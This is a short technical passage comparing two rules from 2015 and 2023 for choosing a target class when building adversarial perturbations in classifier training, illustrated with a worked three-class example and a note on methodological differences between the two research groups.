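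The 2015 and 2023 rules can disagree when the budget is too small to reach any other class. In the earlier three-class example, class B is 0.3 behind with a slope difference of length 1, and class C is 0.5 behind with a slope difference of length 5. C is nearer, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.3, so the 2015 rule always picks it. With a budget of 0.04, a step towards either class leaves the label unchanged, but B would be 0.26 behind after a step towards it and C would be 0.3 behind, so the 2023 rule picks B.

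The methods differ more in practice. Robey and colleagues run a multi-step attack towards each wrong class and use scores, which remain informative when the network is confident, whereas Huang and colleagues take one step and use probabilities. In 2015, Huang and colleagues also did not point out that their argument for holding the perturbation fixed requires both players to use the same loss. They never trained a network with the class-based perturbation, so they could not see whether this mattered.
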